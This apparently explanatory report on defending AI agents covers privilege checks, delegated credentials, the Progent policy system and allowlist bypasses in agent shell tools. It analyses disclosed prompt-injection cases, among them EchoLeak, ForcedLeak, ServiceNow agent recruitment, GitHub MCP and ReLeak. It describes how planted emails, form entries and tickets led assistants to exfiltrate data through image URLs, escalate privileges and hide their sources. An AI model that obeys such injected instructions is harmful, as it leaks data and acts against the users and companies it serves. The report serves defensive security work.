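A harmful call can go wrong in three different places, and each needs its own check:

| Defect | Example in the purchasing assistant | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | The assistant deletes a supplier's record, although the buyer asked for a comparison | A test of whether this caller may use this function |
| Unauthorised argument or target | The assistant may send email, but sends it to the wrong recipient | A test of whether this caller may use the function on this resource with these values |
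| Unsafe interpretation of an argument | The tool that opens quotes treats part of a file name as a route to another folder | Code in the tool that handles the argument only as data |

Unauthorised actions and targets are failures of authority, while unsafe interpretation is a programming error in the tool. A policy can correctly allow a buyer to open quotes and still miss the error, because the function is permitted and the input looks like a file name. The danger is greatest in tools that use a shell, the program that interprets commands for the operating system. A shell gives some characters a special meaning, so text the developer meant to be a file name may contain a second command.

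MS-Agent, a framework from the ModelScope project, includes a tool that runs shell commands. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), the tool had no list of permitted commands and relied on a denylist of forbidden command patterns, which an attacker could get around. Text in a document that the agent was processing could therefore lead it to run commands with all the privileges of the MS-Agent process. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting version 1.6.0rc1 and earlier. The CERT Coordination Center notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and had received neither a patch nor a statement when it published its note on 2 March. It recommends an allowlist, which blocks every command it doesn't name, together with a sandbox and minimal permissions.

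An allowlist can fail too. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users list commands that the agent may run without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that in versions before 2.3, some commands built into the shell ran without being on the list or approved by the user. They could alter what an approved command did by changing environment variables, which are settings that programs read and which Cursor's check did not cover. MITRE's official record, *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation on 14 January 2026.

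The same allowlist had failed at least twice before. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records a bypass in versions before 1.3, and HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0. In both cases, the check missed a second command inside an approved one, and the shell ran it. Cursor told HiddenLayer, a security company, that the allowlist is "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox.

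Flaws of this kind also affect file paths and queries. In September 2026 HiddenLayer published two notices about Mistral Vibe, which approves some commands automatically. A group of 31 commands had no path check, so the agent could open files anywhere on the computer without approval. The permission check also ignored settings placed in front of a command, much as Cursor's had. The Semantic Kernel flaw involved a query and, according to Microsoft, was in the filter function of an in-memory vector store, a collection of texts that an agent can search. The filter should only narrow the search results, but an attacker could use it to run code.

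These advisories do not show how common such flaws are, but they suggest where to fix them. A list of approved commands works only if the check reads each command exactly as the shell will, and Cursor's developers repeatedly missed differences between the two. A tool avoids this problem if it starts one fixed program and passes the argument separately, just as a parameterised query keeps values separate from the SQL. A tool that handles files can work out the full path before checking that it falls within the permitted folder. Coding agents often need a general shell, but the purchasing assistant needs only a function that accepts a quote number and no other input.

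### The model is never the control

In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, with three AWS security specialists, published guidance for companies running or building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their main rule, "The model is never the control". A system prompt may tell an agent to show users only what they are cleared to see, but someone can persuade the agent to ignore that instruction. The group therefore wants code to enforce the limit, and its top priority is to deny every tool call that no rule allows.

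AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls for fixed controls on which tools the agent can use, which operations it can perform and which data it can reach. The agent cannot change these controls, and all its contact with the outside world passes through them.

An article published by O'Reilly argues that such controls have an easier task than filters, which attackers can evade by rewording. A payment either exceeds a fixed limit or does not, regardless of the attacker's wording. The article also warns against having a second model judge whether an action looks dangerous, because an attacker may fool that model too.

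AWS is less absolute about the future, and expects that specialised agents might eventually replace some fixed controls if experience shows that the agents make better decisions. It also sells products that implement its recommendations, including a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, so its priorities deserve some caution, although O'Reilly's argument does not depend on any AWS product.

Model training is still useful under this rule. A privilege check limits what the assistant can do, but the model chooses its actions within those limits, and a better model will attempt fewer harmful calls.

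### What a privilege check decides

A privilege check needs four facts about a call. The caller is the person or program that wants something done, and for an assistant this means both the assistant and the user it acts for. The action is the function, and the resource is the record, mailbox or account it would affect. The circumstances include the amount, the time, the current task and any approval already given. For a call with caller $p$, action $a$, resource $r$ and circumstances $c$, a common rule is

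$$\text{run}(p,a,r,c) \iff \text{some allow rule matches, and no forbid rule matches}$$

The first condition makes denial the default, because a call that matches no rule does not run. If someone connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use it, whereas the opposite default would leave the tool open to everyone. Help Net Security names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as software that can apply such rules at scale. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a company using AWS's Cedar-based service can start by denying everything and then allow individual tools.

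The rule has to cover arguments as well as function names, because the same function can be harmless or very damaging depending on its arguments. O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that approves invoices. Its policy allows amounts up to $50,000, accepts only vendors in an approved registry and requires a person to decide on amounts above $10,000. If the agent proposes to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the code rejects the call before it reaches the payment system and notifies a person. It does so whether a hostile document or an ordinary mistake led to the proposal.

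This check depends on the call arriving in a structured form. If the agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", some other program, probably another language model, would have to interpret the sentence. The agent may still extract values from free text. For example, if an email asks the company to pay a supplier's outstanding balance, the agent can propose an amount, but the code should compare it with the balance in the accounts, not the figure in the email.

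The system that receives the call should therefore do some of the checking. A gateway in front of the tools can compare an amount with a limit, but the accounting system has the records that show whether the company has already paid the invoice. Its checks also apply if a developer later connects an agent that bypasses the gateway. If the accounting system accepts anything from a service account because the gateway should already have checked it, a single gap in the gateway can let an improper payment through.

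Some decisions, such as whether an email is attempted fraud, do not fit a fixed rule. O'Reilly would leave those to the model, limit the consequences by making actions reversible, and require human review above a threshold. AWS recommends human approval for any irreversible action. Its four principles reserve approval for serious actions, such as sending confidential information outside the company. A company can record what the agent proposed, what the reviewer decided and what happened, then relax the approval requirement for one type of operation once the record supports it.

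### Acting with the user's authority

A check can be correct and still use the wrong person's permissions. If the accounting system sees only the assistant's service account, it cannot tell a junior buyer from the head of purchasing. Delegated credentials solve this by having the assistant act with a credential that stands for the user, and the company can also limit what the assistant may do for anyone:

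$$A_{\text{call}} = A_{\text{user}} \cap A_{\text{assistant}}$$

$A_{\text{user}}$ is the set of calls the user may make, and $A_{\text{assistant}}$ is the set the company permits the assistant to make on a user's behalf. The assistant may make only calls that are in both sets. Checking the first set prevents the buyer from reaching other divisions' contracts through the assistant. Checking the second is also necessary because the buyer's own permissions would allow the harmful email.

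Hartman proposes a credential broker that gives the agent no lasting credentials. The agent describes the access it needs, and one part of the broker checks the request against a policy and signs an approval if the request passes. A separate part then issues a credential that covers only that access and expires within seconds or minutes. An attacker would have to compromise both parts, because the first holds no credentials and the second makes no decisions. Low-risk requests go through automatically, moderate-risk ones need a person's approval, and the riskiest also need further proof of identity.

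In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors cloud systems gets a 60-second credential to read performance data. An attacker who takes over the agent during that time can't steal its database and Slack credentials, because they do not exist yet. This is safer than holding every credential permanently, but the agent can still request the next one. An agent that has read a hostile instruction may describe a harmful purpose in ordinary terms, and the broker's policy then has to identify the access as inappropriate. Hartman's proposal is an early draft for the internet's standards body, and he reports no test of it.

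Searches also need to follow the user's permissions. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson want the software to apply those permissions when it retrieves data, and to filter the results before they enter the context. Once a restricted record is in the context, only the model's behaviour keeps the record's contents out of the answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot already restricts retrieval in this way.

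The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools to agents, covers part of this. Its November 2025 specification makes authorisation optional. For tool servers that agents reach over the web, it builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password. The agent obtains a token for a particular server, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token rather than pass on the agent's. This makes it harder to use the server as a confused deputy. A server that runs on the user's computer takes its credentials from the local environment instead.

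An OAuth token can limit an agent to broad permissions, such as reading files but not changing them. The server or a gateway still has to decide whether the buyer's current task justifies opening a particular file, because the token normally does not specify this. Hartman also points out that the protocol does not govern how companies store OAuth credentials, when they renew or revoke them, or which policy an agent must satisfy to receive a credential.

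### A policy for the purchasing assistant

For the buyer's comparison of packaging quotes, a short policy could read:

```
caller:  purchasing assistant, acting for a signed-in buyer
default: refuse

allow  open_quotes(category)
       if category matches the buyer's request
allow  search_contracts(category)
       if category matches the buyer's request
       and the buyer may read those contracts
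allow  send_email(to, body)
       if the only recipient is the buyer's manager
ask    send_email(to, body)
       if every recipient is in the supplier register
```

"Ask" means that the software shows the buyer the recipient and the full text and waits for her decision. Two of the assistant's calls would fare differently:

| | Summary for the manager | Contracts for "verification" |
|---|---|---|
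| Caller | Assistant, acting for the buyer | Assistant, acting for the buyer |
| Action | Send email | Send email |
| Resource | The manager's mailbox | An outside address that is not in the supplier register |
| Circumstances | Packaging comparison | Packaging comparison |
| Matching rule | Email to the manager | None |
| Result | The software sends it | The software refuses it |

The supplier's wording has no effect on either result, because the software decides without reading the quote. It does need a staff directory and a supplier register that no supplier can edit. The policy would also have refused the earlier search for every contract, since the buyer asked only about packaging. If the false procedure had named a registered supplier's address, the software would have asked the buyer.

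The policy checks an email's recipient but not its body, so it cannot detect contract terms that should have been left out of the comparison. The company would need influence tracking to follow those terms into the summary. The policy is also much narrower than the buyer's job. If she later asks the assistant to invite a new supplier to quote, the assistant will refuse because the supplier is not yet in the register. Someone has to write a different policy for that task, and a company with hundreds of tasks may not find anyone willing to write them all.

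### Progent: policies written for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. The software checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, it tells the agent why it blocked a call, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

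In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes also allowing tools to read email, look up the Slack name and send a Slack message. After the agent finds the name, the model narrows the Slack message rule to that one recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call to forward the inbox, and the agent still posts the summary.

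A hostile email could also influence the model that updates the policy. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish updates that remove permissions from those that add any. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The software applies a new policy $P'$ without asking only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

so the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, tests this for each tool. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, because the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

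In tests of Progent, GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test FIDES, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools without considering their arguments, let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work.

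The 1.0% attack success rate is weaker evidence for monotonic confinement than it seems, because the software approved every expansion automatically in these tests. Shi and colleagues did this to simulate a careless user, but it means the low rate came mainly from the model's skill at writing suitable policies. In the same evaluation, the success rate varied with the approval rule. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Denying every expansion gave the lowest rate of the fully automatic settings. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion and removed inappropriate rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the number of approval requests would be manageable if an enterprise assistant's tasks resembled those in the benchmark.

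Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell these apart without knowing which tools to trust. A company usually knows which tools it installed, and manual rules that included such knowledge reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Progent also helped protect Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. AgentDojo attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against the model alone and 0.3% of the time with Progent.

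*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. Requiring approval to expand permissions prevents this only if the approver rejects harmful expansions. The paper also notes that Progent does not protect what the agent writes to the user. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a supplier's text that persuades the agent to prefer its product.

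For the buyer's request, Progent could produce a policy much like the one above before the assistant opened any quote. Following the false procedure would then require expanding the policy twice, once to allow a search of all contracts and once to allow an email to the outside address. The company could deny both expansions automatically, because the comparison requires neither.

### Limits on combining capabilities

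A company that doubts it can foresee every harmful argument can instead limit which capabilities an agent has at the same time. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, who proposed the two-model pattern, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker can hide an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to send the sensitive data out. If any one of the three is missing, an outsider cannot steal data this way. AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse's own account of the guidance, recommends designs in which no single component has all three.

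The purchasing assistant has all three, because it reads suppliers' quotes, can open contracts and can send email to outside addresses. The company could remove the third by having the assistant display its summary and leaving the buyer to send it. The company would also have to block other outgoing connections, including requests to load linked images.

Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

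- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent supervised, through human approval or another reliable form of validation. The third property includes actions such as deleting a record or making a payment, which don't require the agent to send data to anyone. A privilege check on each call could serve as the validation if its rules cover the harm in question.

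Dividing the work between agents helps only if it also limits what they pass to one another. AWS recommends a split like the one in Willison's two-model pattern, but lets the agent that reads untrusted content keep minimal, read-only access. If that agent passes a free-text summary of the quotes to the agent that opens contracts and sends email, the summary may include the false procedure, and the second agent would then have all three properties again.

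An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Suppose another assistant has no access to confidential data, but reads suppliers' messages and updates delivery dates. A supplier could use it to change a competitor's dates and make the competitor look unreliable. To prevent that, the order system has to check that each message changes only the sender's own orders.

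## Which layers failed in disclosed enterprise cases

The purchasing assistant is invented, but since 2025 security researchers have caused similar leaks in several commercial assistants. We can use their reports to test the claim that such deployments fail through context assembly, misplaced trust and unchecked calls. If the claim is right, in each case an outsider's text entered the context and was treated like any other text, the software let that text steer the task, and an action ran without any code checking whether anyone had authority for it. A case counts against the claim if a weak model, loose permissions or a routine bug explains it better.

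### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send company data to an outsider. Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls it the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, even if the victim had not opened the email or clicked on anything.

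Aim Labs assumed that Copilot selects passages by their similarity to the question, so a short email on one subject would match few questions. The researchers therefore wrote a long email, which they expected the software to split into chunks. They headed each part as a guide to something employees often ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated their instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The search gave the personnel department's own guidance no priority over the outsider's email.

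Three protections failed after that. The first was a Microsoft classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reach the model. The email got past it because the attacker addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The second removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common syntax for them in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. The third was a Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images for a page. The list excluded the attacker's server but included several Microsoft services, and one belonging to Teams would fetch any address in a request.

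Copilot's answer could therefore include an image whose URL contained confidential text and led through Teams to the attacker's server. The browser requested the image as soon as it displayed the answer. The email also told its reader never to mention the email, so Copilot left it out of its references.

The model wrote an answer, and the page that displayed it turned part of it into a web request that sent the data. Because the model didn't call a tool to send the data, a privilege check on Copilot's tools alone would have missed this. The third defect therefore includes not just API calls but any output that other software acts on, even if only to display an image.

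Ravia calls the technique an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In effect, Copilot was a confused deputy, using its access on behalf of the email's sender. Ravia says the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and data fetched through Microsoft Graph. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it. Ravia does not explain in his report what Microsoft's patch changed.

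### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. In July 2025 Noma Labs, another security research group, reported a chain of flaws in it with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the report on a security forum. The entry point was Web-to-Lead, a feature that adds people who fill in a form on a company's website to its database as sales leads. Most fields held no more than 80 characters, but the description field held 42,000, enough for detailed instructions.

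The instructions stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to look at the lead and answer the person's questions, an ordinary sales task. Agentforce then followed the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's, collecting the email addresses of the company's other leads and putting them in an image URL. Noma had first checked whether Agentforce would answer a question unrelated to sales, about mixing colours. It did, and Noma took this as a sign that the software hardly limited which requests the agent would accept.

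Salesforce also had a list of permitted image domains. One of them had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, so the browser sent the addresses to a server that was still listed as Salesforce's own. The theft may have been possible without this step, although Noma considers it essential. In Noma's test, the employee also asked Agentforce to draft an email to the lead with the answers, and an inattentive employee could have sent the addresses to the attacker that way.

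The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and now restricts where agents can send output. Salesforce's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* says its patches stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. This protection does not depend on the model recognising a hostile form entry, but the entry can still influence what the agent tells the employee.

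In August 2025, after Noma's report but before its publication, Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm more of Agentforce's standard actions, including cancelling orders, resetting passwords and updating contact details. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason. The requirement would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because it does not cover loading an image.

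### Agents that recruit each other in ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software manages companies' internal requests, such as reports of computer faults, as tickets. Its AI product, Now Assist, has several agents, and one that cannot finish a task can look for another that can. AppOmni, a security company, found that an attacker could exploit this with an ordinary ticket. Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, created a user account that could write tickets but not read other people's. He put instructions in the description of a ticket from that account and then, acting as an administrator, asked an agent to categorise the ticket.

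The categorising agent could only read and summarise tickets. According to the description, it had to copy the contents of a second, restricted ticket into the first before it could finish, and other agents could help. A record management agent on the same team did the copying. The low-privileged user then opened their own ticket and read the restricted text. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

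Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the person who started the interaction. This looks like the delegated authority that the previous section recommended, and the administrator was indeed allowed to read one ticket and change the other. What failed was the separate limit on what the assistant may do for anyone. If $A_k$ is the set of actions that agent $k$ can perform, a hostile ticket could reach

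$$A_{\text{team}} = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n$$

although categorising a ticket needed only $A_1$. Three default settings caused this. The available models supported discovery, the software put agents deployed to the same channel on one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. He advises customers to split agents into single-purpose teams and to require human approval for tools that change records or send email. His attacks worked only where such tools ran without supervision.

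### A public issue and private code on GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects, through a Model Context Protocol tool server. The user has one public project and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on the public project, and the attacker posts one that contains instructions for the agent. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, it follows those instructions, reads the private projects and publishes what it finds in a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anyone can see. In the demonstration, the pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

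The agent was Anthropic's Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, a check that could have stopped the attack. A user who read each request might well have questioned why the agent needed access to a private project to review bug reports. But Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

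Invariant Labs argues that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server alone. It recommends giving agents access only to the projects they need, and offers a rule limiting each session to one project. The rule would have stopped this attack when the agent first tried to open a private project. It would also block legitimate work across two projects, because it does not distinguish between copying private code into a public project and copying public code into a private one. GitHub's server can now attach optional labels that the agent's software can use to make that distinction, but they have no effect unless the software acts on them.

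### The 2026 cases

Much of the team behind EchoLeak joined Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. On 3 December 2026 they published three more flaws in Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. The attack again began with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request. The email could lead Copilot to search for anything the employee had permission to read.

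The data leaked in three ways. In the first, Copilot put confidential text into an image address and a Microsoft service fetched it. Infosecurity Magazine identifies the service as Bing, and TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* identifies it as Teams. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and a background service that inspects stored files opened it. In the third, Copilot ran a short program in a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access, and the program got around the restriction. Microsoft patched the third flaw in September and the others in November.

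TechRadar dates Copilot's image restrictions to after EchoLeak, but Ravia's report shows that a list of permitted domains, which included Bing, was already in place. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw that exposed company files and authentication codes. Vendors can quickly close a route for leaking data like this one, but a large product has many services that fetch URLs, and data could leak through any of them.

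Two cases from August 2026 began with a link instead of an email. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one crafted link could make Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, send out company data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw. The other case, CoSnitch, affected Copilot and combined malicious links with persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker alters what an assistant remembers between conversations. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the security company Varonis found CoSnitch and that Microsoft patched it on its own servers.

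Text from a link may reach the model in the user role, with the user's authority, and ranking sources does not solve this problem. Memory can have a similar effect, because in a later conversation the model may treat a stored sentence as something the user once said.

### The cases compared

The table's last column gives the earliest point where ordinary code could have stopped the attack while still letting the employee finish the original task. These entries are judgements, because nobody repeated the attacks with the checks in place. Most of the assumptions are inferences from how the products behaved, and those for the two link attacks are the least certain.

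| Case | Entry point and route into the context | What the software assumed | Call or output that caused harm | What the vendor changed | Earliest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Copilot | Outsider's email, which the search matched to an employee's question | A relevant passage is a proper source, whoever wrote it | Image address that the browser requested through Teams | Patch in May 2025 | Search leaves outside senders out of questions about company procedures |
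| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | Public web form, which the agent read when an employee asked about the lead | A customer record contains only data | Image address on an expired domain | Recovered the domain and restricted output to trusted addresses | Database query covers only the lead the employee named |
| Now Assist | Low-privileged user's ticket, which an administrator had an agent categorise | Agents on a team may give each other any work | Record agent copied a restricted ticket into the attacker's | Documentation | Categorising agent cannot recruit the record agent |
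| GitHub tool server | Public issue, which the agent read at the owner's request | Access to one project justifies access to all | Public pull request with private data | Optional labels, later | One project per session |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | Crafted link | A link expresses what the user wants | Transfer of company data to an outsider | Fix by August 2026 | User confirms text from a link before the model receives it |
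| CoSnitch, Copilot | Malicious link and altered memory | Links and memories express what the user wants | Leak of sensitive data | Server-side patch | As for RovoBlast, with the same confirmation for new memories |
| ReLeak, Copilot | Outsider's email, which Copilot processed during a normal request | A requirement stated in an email belongs to the task | Image address, generated file or program | Three patches, September to November 2026 | Label check on every address, file and program before other software opens it |

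The check for EchoLeak would protect an employee who asks about leave, but not one who asks for a summary of the day's email, because that summary requires reading the outsider's message. The first dependable check for the email summary is at the output, as in ReLeak. Microsoft would have to apply that output check to every service that might open the result, including those that only inspect stored files.

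Unchecked action is the best supported of the three defects. In the five cases with a detailed account, the software loaded an image, copied a record, published a change, opened a file's link or ran a program, and no code checked the result against what the outsider was entitled to see. Misplaced trust is almost as well supported, since a mailbox, a sales database and a ticket queue are company systems that hold text from people with little or no authority.

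The evidence on context assembly is weaker because these researchers worked from outside and could not see the context in which the model received the hostile text. They could not distinguish a model that ignored a correct origin tag from one that never received it. The GitHub case shows only that the information was available, because the owner's request named a public project and the software could have determined that a stranger might have written the project's issues. Finding out whether such information survives assembly requires studying the code itself.

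### Weak models, loose permissions and ordinary bugs

The email, form, ticket and issue attacks all began with a weakness in the model, since each would have failed if the model had ignored the planted instructions. The best evidence is ReLeak, in which Copilot "rejected a direct instruction" but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to Cato, as quoted by TechRadar. This fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks rather than the source of a text. The weakness is not limited to one supplier, since Ravia describes Copilot as running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the GitHub attack worked on an Anthropic model.

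In EchoLeak, the model followed the email's instructions in every version of the attack, but the surrounding software determined how much harm resulted. Aim Labs' first version needed the employee to click a link. The second put the data in an image address, but the browser refused to load the image because the domain was not on its list of allowed domains. The data left without a click only after the researchers found the Teams service.

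Over-broad permissions are the strongest rival explanation in the GitHub case. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the agent could access private information because the server worked through the user's account. A credential limited to the public project would have prevented the leak whatever the model did, and Invariant Labs' first recommendation is to narrow access. The three-layer explanation adds little here, except that access has to be limited by task as well as by account, because the owner may need wider access for another task.

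The rival explanation, that permissions were too broad, fits the other cases less well. Tightening permissions on shared folders would have reduced what EchoLeak could take, but the employee would still have been entitled to read confidential documents. In the ServiceNow case, the attacker's permissions were appropriately narrow, and the administrator had good reason to have broad ones.

Overly broad permissions can also leak data without an attack. An employee might ask about pay, and the assistant might find a salary spreadsheet that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake. None of the seven cases is of this kind, but that is weak evidence that such leaks are rare. Researchers look for flaws in products and vendors patch them, but a badly shared folder is the customer's mistake, so there is no product flaw to report or patch.

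Ordinary software bugs explain much of how data escaped. EchoLeak depended on a link filter that missed a valid notation, and the third ReLeak flaw depended on a hole in a sandbox. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the EchoLeak case as a chain of bypasses. Ravia also includes traditional flaws in that chain, though he puts prompt injection at its core. ForcedLeak fits this explanation best because somebody forgot to renew a domain, a mistake that would also have weakened the image policy on a page without AI.

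But bug fixes have not been enough. Microsoft patched EchoLeak in May 2025, and the same researchers later used the same entry point to send data out through three other routes. Infosecurity Magazine quotes their complaint that "too little progress has been made". According to their discoverers, the ServiceNow and GitHub cases involved no coding error. The clearest examples of ordinary bugs are the shell-tool advisories in the previous section, where a parser read a command differently from the shell.

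Costello offers configuration as a fourth explanation. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the ServiceNow behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default options. He is right that customers could have changed those options. But he also says that most users and even administrators do not know about the components behind discovery, and a default that few people know about is effectively part of the product's design. His explanation therefore supports the three-layer account in this case, because the settings determine which agents may act for whom.

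Willison's explanation needs fewer assumptions than any of these. In his 2025 note on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, he describes the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products, and as another instance of the "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. The trifecta predicts well which assistants can leak data, and a buyer can check for it without seeing any code. It covers the ServiceNow case only if a ticket inside the company counts as a way to send data out, and it does not cover the test in which an agent made someone an administrator, because that attack stole no data. It also doesn't show a developer which of several checks is missing.

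### What the case reports leave out

Nearly all these cases are demonstrations. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Cato knew of none affected by ReLeak. These statements are reassuring, but both parties have limited evidence. A vendor can see its own servers but may not recognise a successful attack, especially if the assistant leaves the hostile email out of its references.

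The reports are also a selected sample, because researchers publish the attacks that worked. The cases therefore cannot show how often an attack fails or which product is safest. Copilot appears three times in the table, but it is widely used and an attractive target for researchers. Aim Labs, Noma, AppOmni and Invariant Labs all sell products that address the problems they report, so they have a reason to look for striking results, although the affected vendors' patches and statements confirm several of the findings.

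Attacks that steal data may also be over-represented among disclosed cases, because a researcher can prove a leak by showing the stolen text in a server log. If a supplier's quote makes an assistant describe the supplier's price as the lowest, no data leaves the company, so there is no such log. This kind of attack could be easier to carry out than EchoLeak and still rarely be disclosed.

Vendors disclose selectively as well. Noma found a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, that also used an image to send data out. Google resolved it by November 2025, but Noma, quoted by SC Media, says Google has not disclosed the technical details of the fix. Two of the three ReLeak flaws still had only reserved numbers in the public register when Infosecurity Magazine reported them. Salesforce's list of advisories up to 2 October 2025 does not mention ForcedLeak, although the company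 had already patched it. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor fixed how the system assembles context, retrained a filter or blocked only one route for sending data out.

Fixes can also leave some routes open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo that worked without a click and gave the attacker Jira tickets and Confluence documents, even though the organisation had set controls on web search. A setting whose name suggests protection may not cover the channel an attacker uses.

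### Injections on public web pages

Other evidence comes from the prompt injections that attackers actually write. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for them in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as those that tell a reader to ignore its instructions or that address an AI directly. Most of the matches were harmless articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify whether the text belonged to the page or was suspiciously out of place. People then reviewed the results.

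Most of the genuine injections were not attempts to steal anything:

| Purpose | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Prank | Invisible text that tells an assistant to change its tone |
| Guidance | Requests to add relevant context to a summary |
| Promotion | Text that asks assistants to recommend a business over its competitors |
| Deterrence | Requests not to read the site, and one that leads to a page that never finishes loading |
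| Theft of data | A small number of simple attempts, such as a site owner's experiment |
| Destruction | Commands to delete the files on the reader's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed |

Google found no significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that criminals had not yet widely adopted the methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may have started from a very small base. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because assistants are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work.

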